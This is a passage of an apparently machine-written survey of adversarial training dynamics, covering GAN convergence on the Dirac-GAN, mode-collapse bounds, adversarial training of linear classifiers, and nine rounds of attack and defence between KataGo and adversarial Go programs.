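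The Wasserstein GAN fails to converge because its discriminator adapts too slowly. If the cap keeps the slope between −1 and 1, the best slope is 1 when θ is positive and −1 when θ is negative. A discriminator that always had the best slope would push the generator towards 0 from either side. But each time the generator crosses 0, the slope has to move from one limit to the other. The gradient that moves it is proportional to θ, which is tiny near the target, so a fixed number of discriminator steps isn't enough. Close to equilibrium, the cap has no effect and the game reduces to the xy game.

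Taking more discriminator steps per round does not fix the original GAN either. With n_D discriminator steps and n_G generator steps per round, the round's eigenvalues depend only on √(n_D n_G)·h·f′(0). If this number is at most 2, they lie on the unit circle, and the linear test is inconclusive. Above 2, one eigenvalue lies outside the circle, so training is unstable. With h = 1 and one generator step, this happens at more than 16 discriminator steps.

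Different learning rates don't help here. If the generator learns at speed a and the discriminator at speed b, the eigenvalues become ±f′(0)√(ab)i, which are still purely imaginary, so the circle becomes an ellipse. *Stabilizing GANs' Training with Brownian Motion Controller* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) lists two time-scale updates as locally stable on the Dirac-GAN, but its table summarises earlier theory, and the calculation above supports Mescheder and colleagues.

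### Two proofs of convergence and their assumptions

A year before the Dirac-GAN, two papers proved that GAN training converges near an equilibrium. Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, proved it for the traditional GAN with small simultaneous steps, but also found that a Wasserstein GAN can cycle forever near its equilibrium. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proved it for a generator and discriminator with separate learning rates. The Dirac-GAN breaks an assumption of each proof, so it doesn't contradict them.

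Nagarajan and Kolter's main result assumes that the generated data covers the same region as the real data whenever the generator is close to the equilibrium. The Dirac-GAN violates this assumption because the generated point and the real point coincide only when θ = 0.

Instance noise, which adds Gaussian noise with variance σ² to both the real and the generated points, shows why overlap helps. Even when the generator is on target, a sloping discriminator scores some real points as generated and some generated points as real. These errors lower its objective, so training flattens the discriminator. Near the equilibrium, with the original loss, the noise has the same effect as a gradient penalty of strength σ²/2. Data that is naturally spread out already provides some of this penalty, but thin data provides very little. With σ = 0.1, the equivalent penalty is 0.005, and simultaneous updates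 converge only with step sizes below 0.02. So even where the proof applies, the step size it needs may be impractically small.

The proof by Heusel and colleagues assumes that for any fixed generator, the discriminator would converge to a minimum of its own loss, and that this minimum changes continuously with the generator. The Dirac-GAN with θ = 1 has no such minimum, because a steeper slope is always better for the discriminator. The Wasserstein version has a best slope, but it jumps from 1 to −1 as θ crosses zero. A gradient penalty removes this obstacle as well. When the penalty is added to the original loss, a best slope exists, is close to θ/(2g) near the equilibrium, and changes smoothly with θ.

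Mescheder and colleagues then proved convergence for general GANs with either of two simple penalties. R₁ penalises the squared gradient of the discriminator's score at real images, and R₂ does the same at generated images. Neither penalty requires the real and generated data to overlap. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from it, and it covers only runs that start close to the equilibrium.

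Testing this on large networks was somewhat difficult because no available metric reliably detects a failure to converge. On two-dimensional data, where the distance to the true distribution can be estimated, the two penalties did slightly better than WGAN-GP or no penalty. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a GAN without a penalty quickly collapsed to producing only a few kinds of image, while training with the R₁ penalty remained stable.

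WGAN-GP fits the theory less well, since it fails on the Dirac-GAN but did about as well as R₁ and R₂ on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Mescheder and colleagues suggest that it may circle so close to the equilibrium that the images are still good. It may also find a different kind of equilibrium, in which the discriminator's score forms a bowl with the real data at the bottom. Any generated point that leaves the data then gets a higher score, and the slope pushes it back. The Dirac-GAN has no such equilibrium because its discriminator is a straight line, but adding an x² term to the discriminator creates one. In the two-dimensional tests, both WGAN-GP and training without a penalty ended in equilibria of this kind. The Dirac-GAN therefore proves that GAN training can cycle forever, but not that every large GAN will.

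Luo and colleagues prove a stronger result for the Dirac-GAN. Training converges exponentially fast from any starting point when they add random noise that weakens as the parameters approach the equilibrium. Their experiments on full-sized image GANs also showed smaller oscillations, but the proof does not extend to those networks.

### What a penalty achieved in a modern GAN

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, combined the R₁ and R₂ penalties with a relativistic loss, the average of f(D(G(z)) − D(x)), which scores each generated image relative to a real one. They proved that training with this loss alone does not always converge, because on the Dirac-GAN it circles the equilibrium as the original GAN does. With either penalty added, training converges when it starts near the equilibrium, under assumptions similar to those of Mescheder and colleagues.

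Their experiments show that training can diverge early even when it is proven to converge near equilibrium. They used StackedMNIST, a dataset of images that each combine three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 equally common combinations. With R₁ alone, which is enough for the proof, training diverged early under both the standard and the relativistic loss. Varying the penalty strength from 0.1 to 100 did not fix this for the relativistic loss. With both R₁ and R₂, training was stable under either loss.

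Huang and colleagues point out that a new generator is far from equilibrium, so its images look nothing like the real ones. A penalty at real images then has little effect on the discriminator's slope at generated images, and in the failed runs that slope exploded. Near equilibrium the real and generated images coincide, so a penalty at either set limits the slope at both.

Huang and colleagues then built a new GAN, R3GAN, around this loss. They scored its images with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares real and generated images using the features of an image classifier; lower is better. On a standard set of faces at 256 × 256 pixels, R3GAN scored 2.75, against 3.78 for the earlier StyleGAN2. Most of the improvement came from a better architecture. In shorter runs, a stripped-down StyleGAN2 that already used R₁ scored 12.46. Changing the loss brought this to 11.65, and modernising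 the networks brought it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues say the stable loss is why they could drop StyleGAN2's many special tricks and change the networks freely. They have not tested the model on large text-to-image tasks or on ImageNet above 64 × 64.

### A discriminator that a few images can satisfy

A GAN that converges may still have learned only part of the data, a failure called mode collapse. A face generator, for example, might produce convincing faces but only a limited number of them. Arora and colleagues prove that a discriminator of limited size may be unable to detect this, however well it is trained.

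Take m random samples from the real distribution, and imagine a generator that can output only those m images. Arora and colleagues show that if

m ≥ c·p·Δ²·log(L·L_φ·p/ε)/ε²,

then with probability at least 1 − e^(−p), no discriminator with p parameters can beat random guessing by more than ε on the training objective. Here Δ is a limit on how much any single image can contribute to the objective. L says how fast the discriminator's output can change with its parameters, L_φ says how fast the objective can change with that output, and c is a universal constant. Ignoring the logarithm, doubling the size of the discriminator doubles the number of images needed to fool it, and halving ε multiplies that number by four.

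The proof works by counting discriminators. Two discriminators with nearly equal parameters give nearly equal scores, so a finite list can stand in for all of them, and the length of this list grows exponentially with p. For any one discriminator on the list, its average score over m random images is probably close to its average over the whole distribution. The chance of a gap larger than ε shrinks exponentially in mε²/Δ². Once m is large enough to offset the length of the list, it's very unlikely that any discriminator has a gap that large.

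The result covers every discriminator of a given size, so training a new detector with the same architecture wouldn't reveal the problem either. Giving the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because the limit is its capacity. The loop can therefore settle at a point where the detector can't distinguish generated images from real ones, even though the generator's output leaves out most of the data distribution.

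However, the bound does not imply that training will end there. For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is already 100 million, far more than the roughly 200,000 images in CelebA, a common dataset of celebrity faces. The output of a generator limited to 100 million distinct images could still look very diverse.

Arora and colleagues also prove that an approximate equilibrium exists in which the generator wins, if it has at least roughly p² parameters. Their construction combines many small generators and picks one at random for each image. A practical version with five generators and five discriminators raised the inception score on CIFAR-10 from 7.16 to 7.72, while a single GAN with five times as many parameters reached only 7.34.

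### Counting the images a generator can make

To find out whether real GANs lack variety, Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox. In a group of only 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 366 possible dates. In general, duplicates become likely once the sample size is around the square root of the number of possibilities. Their test has four steps:

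1. Generate a batch of s images.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to pick out the 20 closest pairs.
3. Look at those pairs and check whether any are duplicates to a human eye.
4. Repeat with new batches.

If batches of size s contain a duplicate at least half the time, the generator probably makes about s² distinct images.

For a standard GAN trained on CelebA, a batch of about 400 faces was enough to find duplicates, which suggests that the GAN produces at most 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the training set contains. The duplicates did not closely match any training image, so the generator had not simply memorised its data. A mixture of three GANs of the kind Arora and colleagues proposed did no better on this test, so its higher inception score on CIFAR-10 may not mean that it produces much more variety. Another design, which also trains a network to map images back to the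 generator's random inputs, needed batches of about 1,000, which suggests roughly a million distinct faces.

Arora and Zhang tested a different GAN on CIFAR-10, one class at a time. The batch size needed ranged from 50 for cars and frogs to 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships. A batch size of 50 suggests that the GAN can produce around 2,500 distinct images of cars, compared with 6,000 in the dataset.

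They also trained face GANs with eight sizes of discriminator, keeping everything else fixed. The number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. This result matches the theory, although they call the experiment a crude first test.

The test can badly underestimate a generator's variety. If a generator produces one image 10% of the time and is otherwise extremely varied, the test will still find duplicates in a batch of 20. Arora and Zhang reply that such an imbalance is a failure of training. The test also works poorly on blurry images, where even people struggle to decide what counts as a duplicate. The automatic measure may also miss some duplicates, so the true variety could be even lower than estimated.

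A discriminator that scores one image at a time can't detect duplicates, so some later designs let it compare several. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier GAN that covered 857 of the 1,000 digit combinations in StackedMNIST, and 881 when its discriminator also received a measure of the variation within each batch. PacGAN, whose discriminator scores several images together, covered 992.

The loss also matters, because under the standard loss a generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary between real and generated, even if they end up in the same place. The relativistic loss compares each generated image with a real one, which in effect keeps a boundary near every real image. With both penalties, the generator covered 693 of the 1,000 combinations under the standard loss and all 1,000 under the relativistic loss. Natural images have far more than 1,000 varieties,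 and GANs still miss some of them, though fewer than before. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, R3GAN had a recall of 0.59, a measure of how much of the real data's variety a model reproduces. An earlier GAN, BigGAN-deep, had 0.48, and many diffusion models, which train without a discriminator, reach about 0.63.

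## Adversarial training of a linear classifier

Changes to an image that are too faint for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate classifier give the wrong label. Adversarial training is the usual defence. Engineers limit how far an attacker may change each input, search within that limit for changes that raise the classifier's loss, refit the classifier on the changed inputs, and repeat. The classifier is the detector in this loop, and the changes, called perturbations, are its opponent's moves.

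*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies adversarial training of a linear classifier in which each side plays its full best response, whereas GAN training alternates small gradient steps. The paper proves that this procedure can fail to converge even though the game has an equilibrium with a robust classifier.

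### The game

Each input has a label y, either +1 or −1, and a list of numerical features. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a score w·x, and predicts the sign of the score. The attacker can shift each feature by at most ε. The payoff is

E[max(0, 1 − y w·(x + δ))] + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where δ is the shift. The first term, the hinge loss, is zero only if the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. The second term penalises large weights. The classifier lowers the total and the attacker raises it, so the game is zero-sum.

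Balcan and colleagues assume that feature i has mean μᵢ in class +1 and −μᵢ in class −1, and that the features are independent within each class. The game is not convex-concave, so the standard convergence results do not apply.

The worst attack on a given linear classifier is δᵢ = −yε sign(wᵢ). It shifts every feature by the full budget ε in the direction that hurts the correct class, and every input in a class gets the same shift.

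A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, so the attacker can push its mean to or past zero. Otherwise it is robust. This definition depends only on the means, so a feature with |μᵢ| just above ε counts as robust even though an attack can make the two classes overlap almost completely.

### Why the weight on a non-robust feature cannot keep its sign

Take a feature with mean 0.2, a budget of 0.5 and a positive starting weight. In class +1:

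1. The attack lowers the feature by 0.5, so its mean becomes −0.3.
2. The feature now points to the wrong class, so the refitted weight is negative.
3. The attack now raises the feature by 0.5, so its mean becomes 0.7.
4. The refitted weight is positive again, and the next attack takes the mean back to −0.3.

Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight on a non-robust feature can never have the same sign two rounds in a row, though it can be zero. Suppose an attack leaves the feature's mean in class +1 at or below zero, and the refitted weight is still positive. On average, the feature then pushes scores the wrong way or not at all. Because the hinge loss is convex and the features are independent, setting this weight to zero cannot raise the average loss, and it reduces the penalty, so the positive weight was not a best response.

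The attack shifts the mean of a robust feature from 1 to 0.5 if the feature's weight is positive and to 1.5 if the weight is negative, so the refitted weight is never negative.

The flipping can ruin a classifier that also has a good feature. Suppose every input in class +1 is exactly (1, 0.2, 0.2), every input in class −1 is (−1, −0.2, −0.2), and λ = 1. Starting from positive weights, alternation enters a two-round cycle. The table gives the values for class +1, where a positive score is correct:

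| | Features after the attack | Refitted weights | Score on the original input | Score after the next attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd rounds | 0.5, −0.3, −0.3 | 0.5, −0.3, −0.3 | 0.38 | −0.17 |
| Even rounds | 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.41, 0.57, 0.57 | 0.63 | −0.14 |
| Equilibrium | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In every round of the cycle, the classifier labels all the original inputs correctly, but the next attack makes it misclassify all of them. At the equilibrium, the classifier ignores the two weak features and is robust to the attack.

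### When the whole classifier fails to converge

Sign changes alone do not rule out convergence, because the weights could flip while shrinking to zero. To exclude this, Balcan and colleagues consider data with one feature that equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise, plus many weak features whose positive means are below ε. Let m be the length of the vector of weak means and σ an upper bound on the features' standard deviations, with σ at least 1. The weights never converge if ε is more than twice every weak mean and

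p < 1 − ½(σ/m + λ/(2m²)) − ½σ√(2/λ).

This holds when the number of weak features and the penalty λ are both large enough. The weak features are then so informative together that each refit gives them at least a fraction

(1 − ε)² / [(1 − ε)² + Σ(μⱼ + ε)²]

of the total squared weight, where the sum runs over the weak features. The total itself stays above a positive constant. Since none of these weights can keep its sign, each round must change the classifier by at least the combined size of its weak weights, which never vanishes.

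### The equilibrium that alternation misses

The game always has a Nash equilibrium, and all its equilibria share the same classifier, which gives every non-robust feature zero weight. In the equilibrium that Balcan and colleagues construct, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by its mean. In the example, the shift is 0.2, although the budget allows 0.5. The feature's mean is then zero in both classes, so using it would not reduce the classifier's loss. Since the feature has zero weight, the attacker can't increase the loss by shifting it differently.

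The feature's weight must be zero at equilibrium. If it were not, the attacker would apply the full shift to every input where it could still cause a loss. The classifier could then drop the feature without raising its average loss, and doing so would reduce the penalty.

Alternation does not reach this equilibrium because any non-zero weight, however small, causes the full shift of 0.5. It would also leave the equilibrium if it started there, because the attack formula gives no shift when a weight is exactly zero. The feature then returns to its original mean of 0.2, and the next refit gives it a positive weight. The detector in the two-channel game had a similar problem, since nothing kept it at the right mix once the faults were gone.

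The classifier can reach the equilibrium by optimizing directly against the worst case. Substituting the attack formula into the payoff leaves a problem with only one player:

minimise over w: E[max(0, 1 − y w·x + ε Σ|wᵢ|)] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

While the hinge loss is active, a small weight h on a feature with mean 0.2 lowers the average loss by 0.2h and raises the attack term by 0.5h, so the best weight is zero. If the mean is 1, the same weight lowers the average loss by h and still raises the attack term by 0.5h, so the feature is worth using. Direct optimization makes the classifier a Stackelberg leader. Balcan and colleagues call this method optimal adversarial training and prove that it gives zero weight to every non-robust feature.

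### Experiments with full responses

Balcan and colleagues compared alternation with direct optimization over 50 rounds on artificial data. One feature matched the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak features had mean 0.01, against an attack budget of 0.02. Under alternation, the weights kept fluctuating, and the classifier had 100% accuracy on clean inputs and 0% under attack. Direct optimization gave 70% on both, which is what the one robust feature allows. These settings do not meet the conditions of the non-convergence theorem, because the budget is exactly twice the weak features' mean and the 70% match rate is above the limit. Alternation can therefore fail in cases that the theorem does not cover.

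They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using attacks that could change each pixel by up to 64/255 of its range. After 10 rounds, accuracy under attack was about 80% with direct optimization and 20% with alternation. With a limit of 96/255, accuracy was around 50% and 0%, respectively. At 128/255, which is enough to turn every pixel grey, both methods scored 0%.

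Noise in the retraining could also make the weights fluctuate. *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) describes a way to check. The researchers trained an eavesdropper and a detector by full alternating best responses and found no convergence over 20 rounds. As a control, they retrained one side repeatedly against an unchanged opponent. If the results vary as much in this control as they do from round to round, noise could explain the fluctuations. The researchers also measured the correlation between successive rounds, which is strongly negative when play really alternates and near zero when the fluctuations are independent.

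### Recomputing the attack at every step

Engineers usually train deep networks by recomputing the attack for each small gradient step, rather than by full responses. Balcan and colleagues found that alternation with one gradient step per round was about as robust as direct optimization on the handwritten digits. Accuracy under attack fell by 10 percentage points with two steps per round and by almost 20 with three.

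In the three-feature example, the weight on a weak feature hovers between about −0.003 and 0.007 when the classifier takes one step of size 0.01 between attacks. With full refits, it jumps between −0.3 and 0.57. As long as no weight is exactly zero, a gradient step with the attack held fixed is also a gradient step on the worst-case objective.

Danskin's theorem extends this to other models. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it to justify adversarial training of deep networks. Let θ be the network's weights and

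φ(θ) = max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

its worst-case loss on one input. The theorem assumes that the set of allowed attacks is compact and that the loss is differentiable in θ, with a gradient that varies continuously in both θ and δ. The slope of φ in a direction h is then the largest value of h·∇L over all the worst-case attacks. If there is only one worst-case attack δ*, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y),

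where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The best attack does change as the weights change, but near its maximum this has no first-order effect on the loss. Training can therefore treat the attack as fixed while it computes a gradient.

Deep networks do not fully satisfy these conditions, because common components such as ReLU units put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that training should almost never land exactly on a kink.

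The attack may also fail to find the maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and moves the input back whenever it leaves the budget. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses were tightly clustered. This suggests that better attacks are hard to find with gradients, but it doesn't prove that none exist. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that a suboptimal attack can produce a gradient of zero, which stops training.

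Ties between attacks cause a further problem. Mądry and colleagues stated that stepping against the gradient at any worst-case attack lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) gave a counterexample. The weak feature with mean 0.2 provides another. For this feature alone, without the penalty, the worst-case loss near w = 0 is 1 − 0.2w + 0.5|w|. At w = 0 every attack gives the same loss, so every attack is a worst-case attack. If training uses the shift of −0.5, the gradient is 0.3, so the step makes w negative, and the worst-case loss rises by 0.7 for each unit that w falls below zero.

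Ties between worst-case attacks are less serious when the loss is convex in the weights, as it is with a linear classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a version of Danskin's theorem in which the gradient at any worst-case attack is a subgradient of the worst-case loss. Individual steps may raise this loss, but training still approaches the minimum if the step sizes shrink suitably.

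Latorre and colleagues also proposed a corrected update that accounts for ties. On CIFAR-10, it improved robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable. But PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation. Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain this result.

### Recent results on convergence

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss against an attack that is recomputed at every gradient step. They assume that some linear classifier is correct on every training input under every allowed attack. They prove that, for any constant step size, the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest margin under attack. The error shrinks only as fast as ln ln t / ln t, where t is the number of steps.

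The loss can behave much worse than the direction. For any sufficiently long training time T, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the loss after T steps still exceeds a constant that depends only on the budget, whatever the step size. If training continues, the loss goes up infinitely often, whereas in ordinary training on separable data it eventually falls at every step. The dataset is a single input with one large feature and many tiny ones, whose number grows as T⁴. The tiny features are smaller than the budget, so their weights oscillate around zero, and together these oscillations outweigh the progress on the large feature.

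Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, finds a related problem in linear regression with attacks of limited Euclidean length, where no constant learning rate guarantees that training moves steadily towards the minimum.

For deep networks, Feng and Paudice report experiments but do not prove convergence. They measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, in four kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10. In ordinary training with step size η, sharpness usually rises to about 2/η and hovers there. In adversarial training, it rose at first, then oscillated with a downward trend. Small random perturbations did not have this effect, so the effect isn't simply a result of the data changing at every step.

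### Giving the attacker a different objective

Training can also reach a stable but poor result if the attacks are weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against a one-step attack, its accuracy was 95.1% against that attack and 0.0% against PGD. A network of the same design trained against PGD scored 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 3.5% after ordinary training.

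*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre et al., 2023) argues that even PGD usually has the wrong objective. The attacker should cause misclassifications, but it maximises cross-entropy, a smooth loss that is high when the correct class gets a low probability. Suppose there are ten classes. One attack leaves the correct class at 11% and every other class at 10% or less, which gives a loss of 2.21. Another leaves the correct class at 49% and a wrong one at 51%, which gives a loss of 0.71. The attacker chooses the first attack, although only the second changes the prediction.

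Cross-entropy is a sound loss for the classifier because it is an upper bound on the error (up to a constant), so minimizing it also limits the error. Robey and colleagues therefore keep it for the classifier but have the attacker maximize the score of a wrong class minus that of the correct class. The attacker tries each wrong class and keeps the best result. If it finds the maximum, it causes a misclassification whenever one is possible. The two sides now optimize different quantities, so the game is no longer zero-sum. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the case for this formulation.

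In their experiments, the new objective mainly improved the last iterate and did not improve the best checkpoint. Standard PGD training suffers from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks and then falls as training continues. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack was 45.9% at the best checkpoint and 39.5% at the end. With the new objective and the same number of attack steps in training, the figures were 45.2% and 45.0%.

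## Nine rounds of attack and defence between Go programs

Attacking an image classifier takes little computation, since a formula or a few gradient steps will produce an attack for each input. Attacking a program that plays the board game Go takes much more, because the attacker is a neural network that has to learn how to play, and one round of attack can take hundreds of days of computing. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports nine rounds of attack and defence. The defender corresponds to the policy and the attacker to the detector, because the attacker wins by finding faults in the defender's play.

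### The weakness that started the loop

The defender was KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. KataGo learns by playing against itself (self-play). Its neural network suggests and evaluates moves, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. More search steps per move make it stronger.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo. An attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Wang and colleagues added a rule to prevent this and trained a second attacker, which got KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo plays far beyond human strength.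 Yet the attacker is weak in general and loses to amateurs.

Tseng and colleagues thought Go was a favourable setting for a defence. KataGo already played much better than any human, and an attacker can only make legal moves. Go is also a zero-sum game, so playing robustly and playing well should not conflict. The cyclic attack was a clear first target, since people can easily learn to defend against it.

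KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already tried a simpler defence. From December 2022, he started a small share of KataGo's self-play games from positions containing rings. Later versions beat the original attacker, but a retrained attacker still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 search steps. Wu then added positions from that attacker, and its win rate fell to 3% against the May 2024 version. Tseng and colleagues responded by adapting an older attacker to the May version, which took 293 GPU-days (days of computation on one Nvidia V100 chip). The adapted attacker won 75% of games against that version.

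### The procedure

The nine-round experiment started from a June 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker. Each round had two steps:

1. **Defence.** The defender plays 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Training stops when its win rate against the attacker levels off.
2. **Attack.** The attacker trains on games against a frozen copy of the new defender. The defender searches very little at first, and its search doubles whenever the attacker wins often enough, usually 75% of games. Training stops when the attacker wins most games at a chosen amount of search, or when it has used up its computing budget.

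The self-play games were meant to preserve general playing strength, and they mostly did. At 4,096 search steps, the final defender lost 66% of its games against the original KataGo but was still clearly superhuman.

Over nine rounds, training the attacker took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as many as the 282 for the defender. In round 4 alone, the attacker took 1,195 GPU-days and the defender 8. To save compute, Tseng and colleagues cut some later attacks short. In rounds 6 and 8, for example, the attacker never trained against a defender using more than 16 search steps. They were unsure whether training against such weak attackers would improve the defender much.

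### Reading the cross-play table

Tseng and colleagues then played every saved attacker against every saved defender. This table shows which side usually won among the first few versions. Version 0 is the starting point, and each later defender trained against the attacker numbered one lower.

| | Attacker 0 | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 0 | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker |
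| Defender 1 | Defender | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker |
| Defender 2 | Defender | Defender | Attacker | Attacker |
| Defender 3 | Defender | Defender | Defender | Attacker |

Each cell on the diagonal from top left to bottom right pairs an attacker with the defender it trained to beat, and each cell just below the diagonal pairs a defender with the attacker it trained to beat. As in the two-channel game, these results would look the same if the programs were cycling.

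The other cells show that the run was an arms race rather than a cycle. If defender 2 had gone back to defender 0's strategy, for example, attacker 0 would have beaten it, and the bottom-left part of the table would contain a win for the attacker. Instead, the defenders generally won in that part and the attackers won throughout the top right, so each side could beat its earlier opponents.

The real table contains win rates, which depend on how much the defender searches. With very little search, defenders often lost even to attackers they had trained against. With 16 or more search steps they usually won, and at 256 steps each new defender quickly learned to win over 95% of games against the latest attacker. They rarely reached 100%, even though the attackers were weak players.

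Attackers 5, 6 and 8 also broke the pattern on the diagonal, doing poorly against their own defenders at 16 or more search steps. Those defenders could have been unusually robust, or the attackers could have been undertrained. Each defender's row helps to tell which, because it shows how later attackers did against the same defender. Attacker 9 beat all the defenders, even at 4,096 search steps, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three attackers had probably got stuck during training.

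### What each side remembered

The defenders probably did well against old attackers because they kept training on games against them. Each program trains on a sliding window of recent games, and the defender's window was large enough to hold its games from every earlier round. This somewhat resembles fictitious play. Tseng and colleagues had not planned to keep all the old games, but they think doing so probably helped.

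The attackers had no such record because their rounds were much longer, so all the data from one round left the window during the next. They still beat the old defenders, probably because those defenders had seen fewer versions of the cyclic attack. A side can therefore keep beating its old opponents without storing old games, if what works against the newest opponent also works against the earlier ones.

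### Attacking the final defender

Defender 9 could beat attackers 0 to 8, but attacker 9 won 59% of games against it at 4,096 search steps and 42% at 65,536. Training attacker 9 took 26% as much compute as training the defender. The attacker's total includes the original attacker and all nine rounds of attack. The defender's total includes KataGo's original training and all the attackers it trained against.

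A real attacker would probably not have followed the defender through nine rounds, and would see only the finished program. Tseng and colleagues therefore froze defender 9 and trained a new attacker against it, without access to defenders 1 to 8. The new attacker started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack and could beat KataGo only when KataGo barely searched. It won 81% of games at 512 search steps, using less than 5% of the defender's compute.

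This is the fresh-detector test with an attacker as the detector. It tests the defence more fairly than attacker 9 does because it measures the compute an outsider would need, whereas the 26% figure includes the compute used to attack eight earlier defenders. The ninth round of attack took 1,005 GPU-days, under 4% of the defender's total, but it built on all the earlier rounds. A new attacker could also find a different weakness instead of refining an inherited strategy, but this one still found another cyclic attack.

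The new attacker used slightly more search than the defender, at 600 steps per move. But this can't be the main reason it won, because it still won 13% of games with no search.

### The cost of an attack as a measure of progress

Win rates against the latest opponent can't show whether the defender is improving, so Tseng and colleagues propose measuring the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. The attacker may not use more compute per move than the defender. If the defender is improving, the training compute needed should rise.

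Nobody can try every possible attack, so experiments can only give an upper limit on the compute a successful attack needs. For a 50% win rate, the compute used to train the defender is always one such limit, because a copy of the defender would win half the games. An attack is therefore evidence of a weakness only if it takes much less compute than that.

The table below compares attacks on defenders that used 4,096 search steps. The compute listed for each attack includes the training of any earlier attacker it started from.

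| Defender | Attacker | Cost in GPU-days | Share of defender's compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic attacker | 2,223 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,476 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 3,671 | 9% | 75% |
| Defender 9 | Attacker 9 | 7,337 | 26% | 59% |
| Defender 9 | New attacker, early start | 1,401 | 5% | 4% |
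| Defender 9 | New attacker, late start | 2,434 | 9% | 5% |

The "late start" attacker was trained starting from the finished cyclic attacker. Its training took about as much compute as the original attack, but it won only 5% of its games, compared with 97% for the original. So nine rounds of training made KataGo harder to beat at high search.

The defence shows little sign of progress at low search. The late-start attacker won 91% of games at 512 steps. The early-start attacker was winning over 60% at 256 steps after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker learned to exploit the undefended KataGo.

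Measuring an attack's compute as a percentage of the defender's can be misleading. The May 2024 version of KataGo had used almost twice as much compute as the June 2022 version, mostly on ordinary self-play, so an attack using the same amount of compute would come out at about half the percentage against the newer version.

The low win rates at 4,096 steps don't prove that the defender is safe there. Attacker 9 has a strategy that works even at 65,536 steps, and the new attackers failed to find one like it. They might have found one with more training. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high search.

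### Why the defence did not generalise

Every attacker in the nine rounds used a ring, but the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A human player who knows how to beat one version can almost certainly beat them all. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defenders did not learn the general idea and that their training included too few kinds of attack.

Wu makes a similar point in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. Rings can appear in an enormous number of different situations but are rare in self-play, so KataGo has little data to learn from. Each attacker finds one or two of the resulting flaws, and its training then gives it no incentive to find others. If a defender learns only the variants it meets, and each round adds one more and takes hundreds of GPU-days, nine rounds will cover very few.

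But the defence did generalise to some extent. Tseng and colleagues also tested the defenders against an attacker they had never played, which was trained on the December 2023 version of KataGo. The defenders improved steadily up to defender 4 and then levelled off. The attacker won only 5% of games against defender 9. It's hard to say why the improvement stopped, because the attacks also became weaker from round 5 onwards. The defenders may have reached the limit of what they could generalise, or they may have had worse opponents to learn from.

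More search helps with some of the remaining flaws, since the defender is more likely to detect a capture in advance. But it is inefficient against the strongest attackers, because a defender needs a larger increase in search to beat them than to beat a copy of itself.

Another possible explanation was that KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore misjudge a large ring. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A retrained cyclic attacker won 78% of games against this program at 65,536 search steps. The original attacker, which had never played a transformer, still won 2.5% at 512 steps. The researchers now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays itself may never explore positions in which its way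 of judging groups fails.

### Later attempts

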